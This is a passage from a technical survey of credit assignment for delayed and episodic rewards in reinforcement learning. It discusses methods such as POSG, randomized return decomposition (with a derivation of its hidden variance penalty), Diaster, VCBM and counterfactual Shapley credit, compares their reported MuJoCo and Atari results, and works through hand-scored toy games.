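Like RUDDER, IRCR provides no useful signal before the first success. *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with demonstrations that record the states visited but not the actions taken. Its method, POSG, measures the distance d between the states visited in an episode and those in the nearest demonstration, and weights the episode in proportion to exp(−kd), where k is a positive constant. It multiplies this weight by a mixture of the episode's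 return and the demonstration's. The guidance reward for a step is the average of these products over all episodes that pass through the same place, so an unsuccessful episode that stays close to the demonstration still receives some reward. In continuous tasks, POSG, like IRCR, uses only one episode per estimate.

Each comparison averaged ten runs. In a maze where a four-legged robot has to learn both to walk and to find the goal, POSG was the only method that reached it. On a sparse-reward version of Hopper, a single demonstration worked nearly as well as several, though better demonstrations gave better results. The experiments did not include IRCR, so they don't show how much the demonstrations add to uniform credit.

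Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy. The bound assumes that, for some positive λ, every action's advantage under the guidance rewards is at least λ times its advantage under the true rewards. This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because both advantages average to zero in each state under the current policy. The inequality can therefore hold for every action only if it is an equality for all the actions the policy takes, which means the guidance rewards must already rank those actions perfectly. A separate proof that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal under the guidance rewards assumes that all episodes have the same length, which excludes cases like the two routes.

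## Randomized return decomposition: fitting step rewards to random subsets of an episode

The rewards in iterative relative credit refinement don't have to add up to the return of any episode. A stricter approach is to find a reward for each state and action such that the rewards along every episode sum to its return. *Randomized return decomposition* (RRD), the method of Ren and colleagues, trains a neural network to do this. To reduce computation, it estimates the sum from a random sample of steps instead of using the whole episode, which also changes the rewards the network learns.

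### Step rewards that add up to the return

An *additive reward model* r̂(s, a) gives a number to each state and action. Training minimizes the average over recorded episodes of

(G − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t))²

where G is the return and the sum runs over all T steps. This loss makes sense if the return is roughly a sum of hidden step rewards.

In the ten episodes of the corridor game used to illustrate IRCR, the agent opened the door in three, took the key but did not open the door in two, and walked past the key in five. A model that gives 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else matches all ten returns. It gives nothing for taking the key, so the agent still has to learn that the key lets it open the door. An additive model can therefore undo the delay when step rewards are withheld until the end of the episode, as in the locomotion benchmarks, but it helps much less when the hidden rewards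 themselves come late.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used this loss to train a reward model alongside PPO on MuJoCo tasks with episodic rewards. Their version also allows the reward for a step to depend on the whole prefix, and their main results use a Transformer network of that kind. The scores after 5 million steps were:

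| Task | PPO with episodic reward | Cross-entropy method | PPO with learned step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 97 | 1,462 |
| Walker2d | 266 | 205 | 3,217 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 426 | 2,209 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | about 96,000 | 82,579 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 17 | 135 |

Learned rewards helped PPO on every task, although the cross-entropy method, whose scores come from an earlier paper, did better on Humanoid-Standup. On Walker2d, Liu and colleagues also tried learning the rewards with a feed-forward network, which is a strictly additive model. PPO did better with these rewards than with the episodic reward, but it did best with rewards from the Transformer.

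A poor fit can push the policy in the wrong direction. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues also train the policy on the residual G − Σ r̂, which has the same effect as adding RUDDER's correction term at the end of the episode. Training on Walker2d was more robust with this correction.

### What the theory says about learning from returns

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied the additive model in tasks small enough for tables. The agent sees which steps it took and one noisy total. If we count how often each state-action pair occurred in an episode, the expected return is the sum of these counts times the unknown rewards. Finding the rewards is then a linear regression. With the counts of all episodes stacked in a matrix D and their returns in a vector g, the estimate is

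r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀg

where a small positive λ keeps the problem solvable when the data leave some rewards undetermined.

Efroni and colleagues prove that this estimate is close to the true rewards with high probability, but their measure of closeness depends on the data. It allows only small errors for combinations of steps that the agent has often tried, and larger errors for the rest. So the estimate can predict returns well even when its individual rewards are wrong.

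Some of these errors are harmless, as in the corridor game. Every episode includes walking towards the key, then either taking it or walking past it. If we added 5 to the reward for walking towards the key and subtracted 5 from the rewards for both alternatives, every possible episode would keep its total. No amount of data could rule out these changed rewards, but the ranking of policies would also stay the same.

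Other errors are harmful. Suppose that in every recorded episode the agent either took the key and opened the door or walked past the key. The data then determine only the sum of the rewards for the key and the door. A model that gives 1 to the key and 0 to the door fits perfectly, but an agent trained on it has no reason to go on to the door. Only an episode in which the agent takes the key but doesn't open the door can reveal the mistake, so the algorithms in the paper try behaviour whose return is still uncertain.

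The resulting guarantees bound *regret*, the total return an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N episodes, one algorithm has regret of order SAH√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the agent knows the transition probabilities between states. Its average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√N.

With a reward at every step, the best achievable order is H√(SAN), even if the agent must also learn how states follow one another. When the agent sees only returns, the bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), which is 20 for 100 states and 4 actions. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this gap is unavoidable.

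The first algorithm requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable in general. A practical alternative adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data are less informative, and then plans as if the result were correct. With a bonus for rarely tried steps, it also works when the agent has to learn the transitions, with regret of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N. All these bounds are polynomial in the length of the episode, whereas the worst case without additivity is exponential.

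### Two obstacles for neural networks

The regression formula needs a table of state-action pairs, which isn't possible for a robot with continuous joint angles. A neural network can replace the table, but computing the loss for a single return then requires evaluating the network at every step of the episode. On the locomotion tasks, that can take 1,000 evaluations, while soft actor-critic makes an update from 256 transitions. RUDDER's LSTM has a similar problem. To save time on Atari, Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut games into chunks and stopped gradients from flowing back more than 128 steps.

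The other obstacle is that the data contain far more steps than labels. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps provide a million transitions but only a thousand returns. A large network could memorize one distinctive step in each episode and assign the entire return to it. This would fit the data perfectly but give the agent almost no guidance on what to do next.

### Sampling K steps

RRD draws K distinct steps at random from an episode of T steps. It adds up their predicted rewards, multiplies the sum by T/K to estimate the total for the whole episode, and compares the result with the return:

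(G − (T/K) Σ_{t∈I} r̂(s_t, a_t))²

Here I is the random set of steps. Every step is equally likely to be in I, so on average the scaled sum equals the sum over the whole episode.

Training alternates between the reward network and the policy. The agent plays an episode and stores it with its return. The program then samples a few stored episodes, draws K steps from each, and adjusts the reward network to reduce the loss. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. RRD adds no correction term, so the theorem about equal returns guarantees that the best policy stays optimal only if the fitted rewards sum to the returns.

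Sampling can give correct step rewards a higher loss than an even split of the return. Suppose a four-step episode has a return of 1 and the network correctly predicts step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With K = 2, there are six possible pairs of steps. The three that include the last step give an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2, and the other three give 0. The estimates average to the correct return of 1, but each is off by 1, so the average loss is 1. If the network had predicted 0.25 for each step, every pair would have given exactly 1 and the loss would have been zero.

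### The hidden penalty on uneven rewards

This effect has an exact formula. Let Ĝ be the sum of all predicted rewards in an episode and X the scaled sum over the random subset. We can write the error G − X as (G − Ĝ) + (Ĝ − X) and square it. The average over random subsets is

E[(G − X)²] = (G − Ĝ)² + 2(G − Ĝ) E[Ĝ − X] + E[(Ĝ − X)²].

The middle term is zero because X equals Ĝ on average. The last term is the variance of X. For sampling without replacement, a standard result from statistics gives this variance, and the loss becomes

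RRD loss = (G − Ĝ)² + T² σ² × (1/K)(1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

where σ² is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode, that is, their average squared distance from their own mean. In the four-step example, σ² is 0.1875, T² is 16 and the weight is 1/3, so the penalty is 1.

RRD therefore minimizes the original loss plus a penalty for rewards that differ from step to step. For T = 1,000, the weight on T²σ² is:

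| K | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 64 | 0.0146 |
| 128 | 0.0068 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

The weight of 0.0146 multiplies a million times the variance, so the penalty can be large. If the predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 146, as much as the squared error from misjudging the return by 12. The penalty hardly matters if returns run into the thousands, but it dominates the loss if the return is 0 or 1.

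The penalty is never negative, so the RRD loss is an upper bound on the original loss, and the bound tightens as K grows. A low RRD loss therefore guarantees a good fit, but a good fit can still have a high RRD loss, as the four-step example shows.

At K = 1, the network must predict the whole return from any single step. If all episodes have the same length, the best prediction for a state-action pair is the average of G/T over the episodes that contain it, which is uniform redistribution. For episodes of different lengths, the proof by Ren and colleagues gives a weighted average,

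r̂(s, a) = Σ T·G / Σ T²

with both sums over the episodes that contain the pair. Long episodes dominate it. If a step occurs once in a 10-step episode and once in a 100-step episode, both with a return of 1, the plain average of G/T is 0.055, but the formula gives 0.011.

The penalty can also be removed. RRD estimates the variance from the same K steps and subtracts

T(T−K) / (K(K−1)) × Σ_{t∈I} (r̂_t − r̄)²

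where r̄ is the mean predicted reward in the subset. The result is an unbiased estimate of the original loss, although single estimates can be far off. In the four-step example, pairs with the last step now give a loss of −1 and the others +1. They average to the correct value of zero.

### Results on locomotion tasks

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on MuJoCo tasks with episodic rewards and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Each update of the reward network used four subsets of 64 steps. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic and ran each method 30 times, which is unusually thorough for this literature. They compared RRD with RUDDER, IRCR, GASIL and LIRPG. GASIL rewards the agent for imitating its own best episodes, and LIRPG learns an extra reward by measuring how that reward affects the agent's true score.

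RRD generally learned faster than all four and ended with better policies. Its learned rewards also tracked the distance the robot moved forward at each step, so the model had largely recovered the hidden step rewards. Because IRCR's original experiments used different settings for soft actor-critic, Ren and colleagues checked whether the settings mattered. The standard settings helped IRCR on some tasks and made it less stable on most, but neither version did better than RRD overall.

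Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's poor results to the difficulty of predicting returns over long episodes and to the method's need for fresh data from the current policy. The benchmark's design also favours an additive model. RUDDER's strength is finding a rare early event that decides the outcome, and these tasks contain few such events.

The ablation varied K from 1 to 128 while keeping 256 transitions in each update, so a larger K also meant fewer episodes per update. Larger values generally did better, but beyond a moderate size the gain was marginal except on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah has the longest episodes because it never ends early, and the penalty in the formula grows with episode length. At K = 64, the factor multiplying σ² is about 14,600 for an episode of 1,000 steps and only 57 for one of 100 steps. HalfCheetah therefore has more to gain from a larger K than a robot that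 often falls over, whose episodes are shorter.

### Why a biased loss did better

On most tasks, RRD with the penalty beat the unbiased version without it. This is surprising at first, because the unbiased version minimizes the loss we care about.

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations. When many reward functions fit the data, the penalty favours those that spread rewards evenly across steps, which rules out solutions that put the whole return on one memorized step. Even rewards also make the estimates from different subsets of an episode more similar, so the updates to the network are less noisy.

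Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because subtracting the variance estimate removes the penalty but can also add noise. Computing the original loss on all 1,000 steps would remove only the penalty. The closest test is in a later paper, *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023). One setting of its method amounts to fitting step rewards to whole episodes, and that setting performed poorly on all four tasks tested. This suggests that sampling noise is not the whole explanation, but the comparison is inexact because the method learns its step rewards in two stages.

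In the ablation over K, K = 1 favors even rewards most strongly but does not perform best, so evenness helps only up to a point. The best setting seems to be a small penalty on unevenness that breaks ties between reward functions without overriding the data.

As with IRCR, even rewards may suit locomotion because running repeats a good stride. In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) measured how strongly the true reward at one step correlates with the reward at the next. The correlation was 0.92 on Hopper, 0.91 on Swimmer and 0.88 on Walker2d, but only 0.55 on Ant and about 0.01 on Reacher. These correlations only partly support the idea, because RRD's penalty ignores the order of the steps. Rewards of 0 in the first half of an episode and 1 in the second half are highly correlated from step to step, yet they incur a large penalty.

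Xiao and Jiao conclude instead from their figures that a step's reward should not depend on the current state and action alone. This doesn't follow, because a robot's speed changes little from one step to the next, so rewards that depend only on speed will be correlated too. Their method predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. It compares each mean with the return minus sampled rewards for all other steps, and gives less weight to errors where the predicted uncertainty is large. The ordinary squared loss is the special case with a fixed standard deviation and no sampling noise. They report faster learning and better policies than earlier methods, but training again requires predictions for every step of an episode.

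### Atari and very long episodes

An appendix to the RRD paper reports tests of the method on four Atari games, again with a single reward at the end of each episode. The tests use deep Q-learning, with one subset of 32 steps per update and five runs per game. RRD beat all the baselines on three games. IRCR did better on Road Runner, perhaps because it has no reward network that must learn to interpret images.

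Games like these can be far longer than the locomotion tasks. An episode of Pong can last more than 20,000 steps, so the full loss would take a lot of computation and the penalty becomes very large. Suppose the player wins 21 points and loses 9 over 20,000 steps, for a return of 12. At K = 32, a model that gave exactly +1 or −1 for each point and 0 otherwise would have an RRD loss of about 18,700, while a model that predicted zero everywhere would have a loss of 144. On a game like this, RRD cannot be recovering the true step rewards. If it helps the agent, it must be by giving slightly higher rewards to situations that occur in better games, much as IRCR does.

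### When one step decides everything

The same arithmetic applies whenever a single step determines the return. Suppose all episodes have 1,000 steps, half of them succeed, and success depends entirely on one decisive step that looks different from all others. The other steps tell us nothing. The true reward for the decisive step is then 1 more than the reward for an ordinary step. The RRD loss is lowest when the difference is

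K / (2T − K).

At K = 64, the difference is 0.033, so the model shrinks the reward for the decisive step to a thirtieth of its true size and spreads most of the remaining credit over ordinary steps. The difference would be 0.34 at K = 512, and it would reach 1 only at K = T.

The agent might still learn the right behaviour, because the decisive step keeps the highest reward and all episodes have the same length. The reward is also 66 times as large as it would be at K = 1. But a neural network's errors could easily obscure a bonus of 0.033, and the ordinary steps now give a small positive reward. If episodes could differ in length, the agent might gain more by prolonging an episode than by taking the decisive step. The unbiased version or a much larger K would be safer for a task like this.

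### When the return is not a sum

Suppose the corridor contains a red key and a blue key, then a red door and a blue door. The agent chooses one key and one door, and succeeds only if their colours match. If it tries all four combinations equally often, each key and each door leads to success half the time. When the state doesn't show which key the agent holds, the best additive model predicts a return of 0.5 for every combination, so the agent has no reason to prefer any choice.

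If the state does show the key, opening the red door while holding the red key is a distinct state-action pair, and the model can assign the whole reward to it. So whether a return is additive depends partly on what the state records. Adding the missing information to the state can make the return additive, but the designer has to know what is missing.

The standard benchmarks cannot reveal this weakness. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, changed how the delayed reward combines the hidden step rewards. They used five control tasks with delays of 5 to 500 steps and three rules:

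- adding up the squares of the step rewards, with their signs kept
- squaring the sum of the step rewards, again with its sign
- a weighted sum that strongly favours the highest step rewards

Methods that assume a plain sum, including RRD and IRCR, did much worse under the rule that favours the highest rewards. An earlier method by Han and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, but it worked only for short delays.

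Under the first rule, an additive model can represent the total exactly, because the square of a step reward still depends only on the current state and action. The rule therefore doesn't really test additivity, though Tang and colleagues present it as a test of that. If RRD does worse under this rule, there must be another cause, such as squared rewards being more uneven. The results also come from only three runs per setting.

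Tang and colleagues' method, CoDeTr, predicts the delayed reward as a weighted sum of step rewards. Each step's reward depends on everything up to that step, and its weight depends on the whole stretch that the delayed reward covers. When the delayed reward was a plain sum, the learned weights stayed close to 1 and performance was comparable to that of the best earlier methods. When the highest rewards dominated, the weights peaked at the steps where they occurred. Adding weights therefore seems to do little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, but the method again needs a network that reads whole sequences.

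### Scoring longer pieces

Diaster, a method by Lin and colleagues, lies between RUDDER and the additive model. It cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score the two parts so that the scores add up to the return. The reward for a step is the score of the prefix ending with that step minus the score of the prefix ending just before it. A second network learns the average of this difference for each state and action, so the reward given to the policy does not depend on the past.

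On seven MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most and was slightly behind on Humanoid-Standup. It worked best with one to five cuts. It did poorly with no cuts, where the network predicts returns without dividing them, and with a cut after every step, where it becomes the plain additive model. Removing the second network also hurt performance on all four tasks where this was tested.

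Diaster only partly relaxes additivity. Suppose an episode has a return of 1 only if the agent presses two switches, and the state does not record the first press. If the cut falls between the presses, the scores of the two halves must add up to 1. If either half, or both, is replaced with one that lacks a press, the scores must add up to 0. No set of scores satisfies all four conditions, so the network can represent the combination only when both presses fall on the same side of the cut.

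Efroni and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which the return is a nonlinear function of the sum of step rewards, such as an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability of success. This would handle the two switches, since the sum could cross a threshold only after both presses. It would not help with the coloured keys and doors, where no choice is better than another on its own.

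Other methods enforce the total differently or not at all. *EBaReT* (2025) deals with automated bidding for advertisements, where rewards arrive for groups of steps called bags. It gives each step a score d and a share of the bag's reward in proportion to exp(d/β), where β controls how unequal the shares are. The shares always add up to the bag's reward, but they are all positive, so no step in a successful bag can receive a negative reward. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) drops the constraint that step rewards add up to the return, so the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. It trains a Transformer to predict returns and reads step rewards from the network's attention weights and the values they multiply.

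*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) keeps the total reward exact without fitting a sum. Its program builds a graph that links each outcome to the earlier events that explain it, then passes the reward backwards, dividing each event's share among the events that explain it. The process stops at a fixed depth, when no earlier explanation exists, or when the amount is too small. A reward for opening a door could pass to the key across a single link, however many moves lay between them. The total is right even if the explanations are wrong, so the quality of the credit depends entirely on the graph.

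## One episode scored by all four methods, and tests of the scores

A four-step game is small enough to score by hand with all four methods. At step 1 the agent takes a key or leaves it, and at step 2 it waits. At step 3 it tries to open a locked chest or walks on, and at step 4 it waits again. The return is 1 if the agent took the key and tried to open the chest, and 0 otherwise. The agent picks each option with probability 1/2, so one episode in four succeeds on average. The state records everything that has happened so far.

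The table shows the rewards for the four steps in a successful episode and in a near miss, where the agent takes the key but walks past the chest.

| Method | Success | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER with a perfect predictor | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 |
| IRCR with a table | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Align-RUDDER | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, then a correction of −0.5 |
| RRD, most even perfect fit | 0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.125, 0.125, −0.125, −0.125 |

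### How the scores come about

Half of the episodes with the key succeed, so RUDDER's prediction is 0.5 once the agent has taken the key. Waiting doesn't change the prediction. Trying the chest raises it to 1, and walking on lowers it to 0. The 0.5 for the key includes the agent's 0.25 chance of success at the start, because RUDDER measures the first change from zero.

IRCR gives each step the average return of the episodes that contain it. Taking the key and waiting with it occur equally often in successes and near misses, so both get 0.5. Trying the chest with the key and the wait that follows occur only in successes, so both get 1. The rewards add up to 3 in the success and 1 in the near miss, although the returns are 1 and 0. The mismatch does no harm here because all episodes have the same length.

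Suppose Align-RUDDER's clustering ignores waits. Every successful demonstration then consists of two events, the key and the chest. Each makes up half of all events and has its own alignment column, so each has a profile score of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 and earns half of the return. In the near miss, the agent keeps its 0.5 for the key until the final correction, whereas RUDDER removes the credit for the key as soon as the agent walks on. If waits counted as events, each wait would earn 1/6, and the key and the chest would each earn 1/3.

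RUDDER's and Align-RUDDER's scores for the successful episode match only by coincidence, because Align-RUDDER's scores don't depend on how often the agent itself tries the chest.

An additive model fits perfectly if its rewards add up to 1 along the success and to 0 along every other episode. It can put the whole reward on trying the chest with the key, put it on the last wait of a success, or split it between the two. The penalty in randomized return decomposition (RRD) breaks the tie in favour of even rewards. In a perfect fit, the average reward within each episode is fixed, so the most even fit has the smallest sum of squares. Let x be the reward for taking the key and also for the wait after it. The last two steps must then earn 0.5 − x each in the success and −x each in the near miss. Over the two episodes, the sum of squares is

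4x² + 2(0.5 − x)² + 2x²,

which is smallest at x = 0.125. Episodes without the key get zero at every step.

RRD itself gives more even rewards but fits the returns slightly less well. If it samples two of the four steps at a time, its loss is lowest at (0.125, 0.125, 0.3125, 0.3125) for the success and (0.125, 0.125, −0.0625, −0.0625) for the near miss. These add up to 0.875 and 0.125, while the actual returns are 1 and 0. If it samples one step at a time, the rewards are a quarter of IRCR's.

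### Predicting the outcome and recovering the reward

As in the corridor game, differences between predictions reward the steps where success became more likely, while an additive model estimates which steps earned the reward. If the game gives a reward of 1 for opening the chest, the hidden step rewards in the successful episode are (0, 0, 1, 0), and a model that recovers them assigns no reward for the key.

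The first kind of score depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent learns to always try the chest, taking the key guarantees success. A perfect predictor then gives the four steps scores of (1, 0, 0, 0), and opening the chest earns nothing because success was already certain. The hidden reward for opening the chest is still 1, but the new episodes contain no near misses, so they no longer determine that reward. The perfect fit that spreads reward most evenly gives 0.25 to each step of a successful episode.

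The two kinds of score also suit different learners. An agent that only averages immediate rewards, as RUDDER's theory permits, can learn both choices from RUDDER's scores. It would learn from the hidden rewards to try the chest, but not to take the key. It would learn neither choice if the additive model had put the whole reward on the last wait. RRD's penalty helps because it moves some of the reward back to the key. An agent that learns Q-values can learn both choices from any of the perfect fits, though slowly if the key and the chest are far apart.

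How well a method does in an experiment depends partly on the test used. A perfect RUDDER predictor would do badly on a test that compares its scores with the hidden step rewards, and a perfect additive model could fail a test of whether the key gets credit.

### When the model cannot see the key

Now suppose the additive model's inputs include the agent's actions but not whether the agent holds the key. With a constant term, the best fit is −0.25, plus 0.5 for taking the key and 0.5 for trying the chest. It predicts 0.75 for the success, 0.25 for the near miss, 0.25 for trying the chest without the key, and −0.25 for doing neither, each off by 0.25.

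An agent trained on these rewards still learns to take the key and try the chest, but it also learns to try the chest without the key, which carries no penalty in this game. If each attempt carried a penalty of 0.2, the model would still give 0.3 for an attempt, and an agent without the key would keep making attempts that can't succeed. RUDDER's LSTM can avoid this mistake by storing in its memory whether the agent has taken the key.

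### Locomotion tests

In every comparison below, the inventors of a new method ran the older methods themselves. They had more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the older ones, so a small lead is weak evidence that the new method is better.

Diaster, the method of Lin and colleagues, scores a prefix and the rest of the episode so that the two scores add up to the return. In the chest game, let x be the score of the prefix that ends with the wait after taking the key. The rest of the episode must then score 1 − x if the agent tries the chest and −x if it walks on. Any x works, so Diaster doesn't determine how much credit the key should get either. Lin and colleagues prove that if the scores fit exactly, the Q-values under the new rewards differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the choice of action is unaffected.

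Their comparison on seven MuJoCo tasks also included RUDDER, which did worse than Diaster on all seven. On four of them, they plotted each step's learned reward against the distance the robot moved forward. The reward rose almost steadily with distance, much like the hidden reward. This is good evidence that Diaster recovers step rewards where they exist, but we can't tell from these tasks whether it would credit a key.

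In a separate test, where a ball had to reach a goal in a maze, Lin and colleagues mapped the total reward that Diaster predicted from each position. The map pointed most clearly towards the goal when they cut episodes at ten points. But on the locomotion tasks, one or five cuts gave the best policies. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that scores that look right to a person may not be the best for training.

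Xiao and Jiao tested their method, which predicts an uncertainty for each step's reward, only against RRD. They left out IRCR and RUDDER, saying the RRD paper had already covered them. They fixed RRD's sample size at 64 steps and used six tasks, five from MuJoCo and one with a two-dimensional walking robot. They report in one place that their method won consistently, and in another that it won on most of the MuJoCo tasks.

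They attribute the gains to correlations between the rewards of neighbouring steps. But they also report gains on the two-dimensional walker, where the correlation was only 0.30, and they did not test any task where it was close to zero. Another possible cause is that their method uses every step of an episode at each update, while RRD uses only a sample. A comparison with ordinary least squares on whole episodes would have helped separate the two explanations.

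The hidden rewards are not necessarily the best rewards to learn from. Qu and colleagues, whose method has a language model write code that summarizes the robot's state, compared their agent with a reference agent trained on the simulator's own step rewards. Their agent did better on some tasks, although it saw only the return. The language model, GPT-4o, had information about the task and the meaning of each number in the state, so its code could pick out useful features. The result therefore shows the value of this information as well as of the decomposition.

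### A single decision followed by fifty steps of noise

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (VCBM) tests RUDDER on a task where the right decisions are known. The agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. Nothing it does in the next 50 steps matters, but two counters go up at random and add to the cost of delivery. An unrepaired watch brings in nothing and costs nothing. The average amounts for a repaired one are:

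| Brand | Sale price | Repair | Brand's own delivery cost | Cost from the counters | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 4.5 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 18 | 18 | −1.5 |

The agent should therefore repair only brands 1 and 2. This is hard to learn from a few episodes because the profit on a single watch has a standard deviation of about 11, nearly all of it from one of the counters.

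VCBM counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. A statistical test then shows that only the "repaired" flag depends on what the agent does. After that, VCBM ignores the counters and keeps an average return for each combination of brand and decision. The paper compares VCBM with a new implementation of RUDDER that uses a small LSTM. It lists the settings for this implementation but does not describe any search for better ones.

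Each method had 20 runs, and a run ended when 95 percent of its last 750 decisions were correct. VCBM took 1,532 episodes on average and RUDDER took 3,327. The typical ratio between them was larger than these averages suggest, because one VCBM run took 7,757 episodes while the other 19 took 1,196 to 1,221. RUDDER's median was 2,829. In the slow VCBM run, an early series of expensive deliveries may have made a good brand look bad, after which the agent would rarely have repaired that brand again.

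The difference is too large to be chance, but the task suits VCBM very well. With one decision per episode, averaging returns by brand and decision is Monte Carlo estimation. RUDDER could in principle do better by assigning the counters' costs to the steps where they arise, which would remove most of the noise, but training the LSTM seems to have taken more episodes here than this saved. The test has no plain Monte Carlo baseline, so it doesn't show how much the search for causes contributed. It also can't show how the methods compare when an episode contains several decisions that depend on one another.

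### Scores checked against known causes

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) tested the scores directly in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, using a task called SkillLuck. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the return is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides, and the last action has no effect. They argue that a good method should give the last action on the luck branch no credit, and should give the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch, but RUDDER did neither.

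The failure on the first action comes partly from how credit is defined. For an agent that acts at random, both branches have an expected return of 0.5, so a perfect predictor gives the two first actions equal credit. The skill branch is better only for an agent that chooses well at the end, and RUDDER's scores reflect this only once the policy has improved.

The other failure is a bigger problem for RUDDER. A perfect predictor would not change its prediction after an action that has no effect, and the result of the coin toss would go into the correction term. The credit RUDDER gave this action therefore probably came from errors in the LSTM, or from counting the correction as part of the last action's reward.

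Li and colleagues propose replaying a recorded episode in a simulator with some of the actions redrawn from the policy. Wherever the state and action are the same as before, the replay keeps the same random events. The credit for an action is its *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. It is the average difference that redrawing the action makes, over all possible orders of redrawing the actions.

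In the successful episode of the chest game, redrawing either choice alone lowers the expected return from 1 to 0.5, and redrawing both lowers it to 0.25. Redrawing the key choice lowers it by 0.5 if we redraw that choice first and by 0.25 if we redraw it second, so its score is the average, 0.375. The chest choice gets the same score. The scores are (0.375, 0, 0.375, 0) for the success and (0.125, 0, −0.375, 0) for the near miss, where the zeros belong to the two waits. In each episode, the scores add up to the return minus 0.25, the policy's average return.

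Li and colleagues also scored a 13-step solution of DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The scores depended strongly on how the replacement actions were chosen. When they were random, nearly all steps got similar credit, because a random agent is likely to fail at any of them. When they came from an agent that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key and opening the door got similar credit in both cases.

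They then trained agents on a 100-step version of SkillLuck, with 50 runs per setting. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the new method beat all the others, including RUDDER. The noise in the return then has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the better branch is worth only about 0.5 more. Replays can cancel much of this noise because they reuse the same random events, an advantage RUDDER lacks.

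In another test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while each step offered a smaller, immediate reward for giving up. All methods started with one successful episode in memory. Every older method had failed by a length of 15, and only the new method, combined with a memory that replays important stretches of past episodes, kept working beyond 10. But it ran 16 extra simulations for every real episode, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage was in the number of episodes, not the total amount of simulation. Their table of settings covers only their own method, so it is hard to judge how well they tuned RUDDER.

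### Moving reward to the causes a language model names

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplies explanations, and the program follows them to move reward back to earlier events. The experiments compare this approach only with plain PPO and the method of Qu and colleagues, not with any of the four methods.

One test used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, with all rewards withheld until the end. Three sample episodes had a return of 4, with 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. Moving the reward back by one link put it on these three achievements, where the agent had earned it. Moving it back by a second link put it on the table and the pickaxe that had made them possible. The number of links therefore determines whether the method recovers the original rewards or credits the preparation for them.

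The second link can remove the incentive for a useful action, as the chest game shows. In the published algorithm, an event that has its own explanation passes on all the reward it receives. Suppose the model identifies the chest as the cause of the success and the key as the cause of the chest opening. After two links, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) in the success and zero throughout the near miss. The totals are right, but no reward follows the choice to try the chest, so a learner that judges an action by the rewards that follow it would have no reason to try. The comparisons on Crafter used only one link, which avoids this problem.

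In those comparisons, PPO barely improved on random play. The new method scored only slightly higher than the method of Qu and colleagues when episodes had at most 150 steps, but about twice as high at 1,000 steps. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to make new ones, all methods solved the tasks that need two combinations. On tasks that need three, the new method came close to a version that knew the true recipes, while Qu and colleagues' method barely learned. Claude probably knew many of the game's recipes or could guess them, so these results show what prior knowledge can add when a reward is late, not that an agent could have learned the same links from its own episodes.

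A test on film recommendations shows the role of prior knowledge more clearly. The agent recommended up to 30 films in a session and learned from one of four kinds of reward: the simulated rating of each film, the total at the end, equal shares of that total, or shares chosen by Claude. Claude's shares gave the best results, better than the individual ratings. Yet each film's simulated rating did not depend on the films before it, so there was no delayed effect to find. Claude also saw the films' titles and average ratings and a profile of the user, and a different rating model scored the final policy. Results got worse when the prompt left out the titles, which suggests that Claude was adding knowledge about films and not just dividing the total more accurately.

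## What changes when the label compares two segments

Fitting step rewards to returns requires a number for every episode, which a preference label does not provide. But Christiano and colleagues' method, the standard way to learn from such labels, is already an additive return decomposition, because it scores each segment by summing its predicted step rewards.

Only the loss is different. The squared error used for returns compares one sum with one observed total, whereas a preference label involves two sums, S_A and S_B. If the judge preferred A, the loss is

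−ln σ(S_A − S_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

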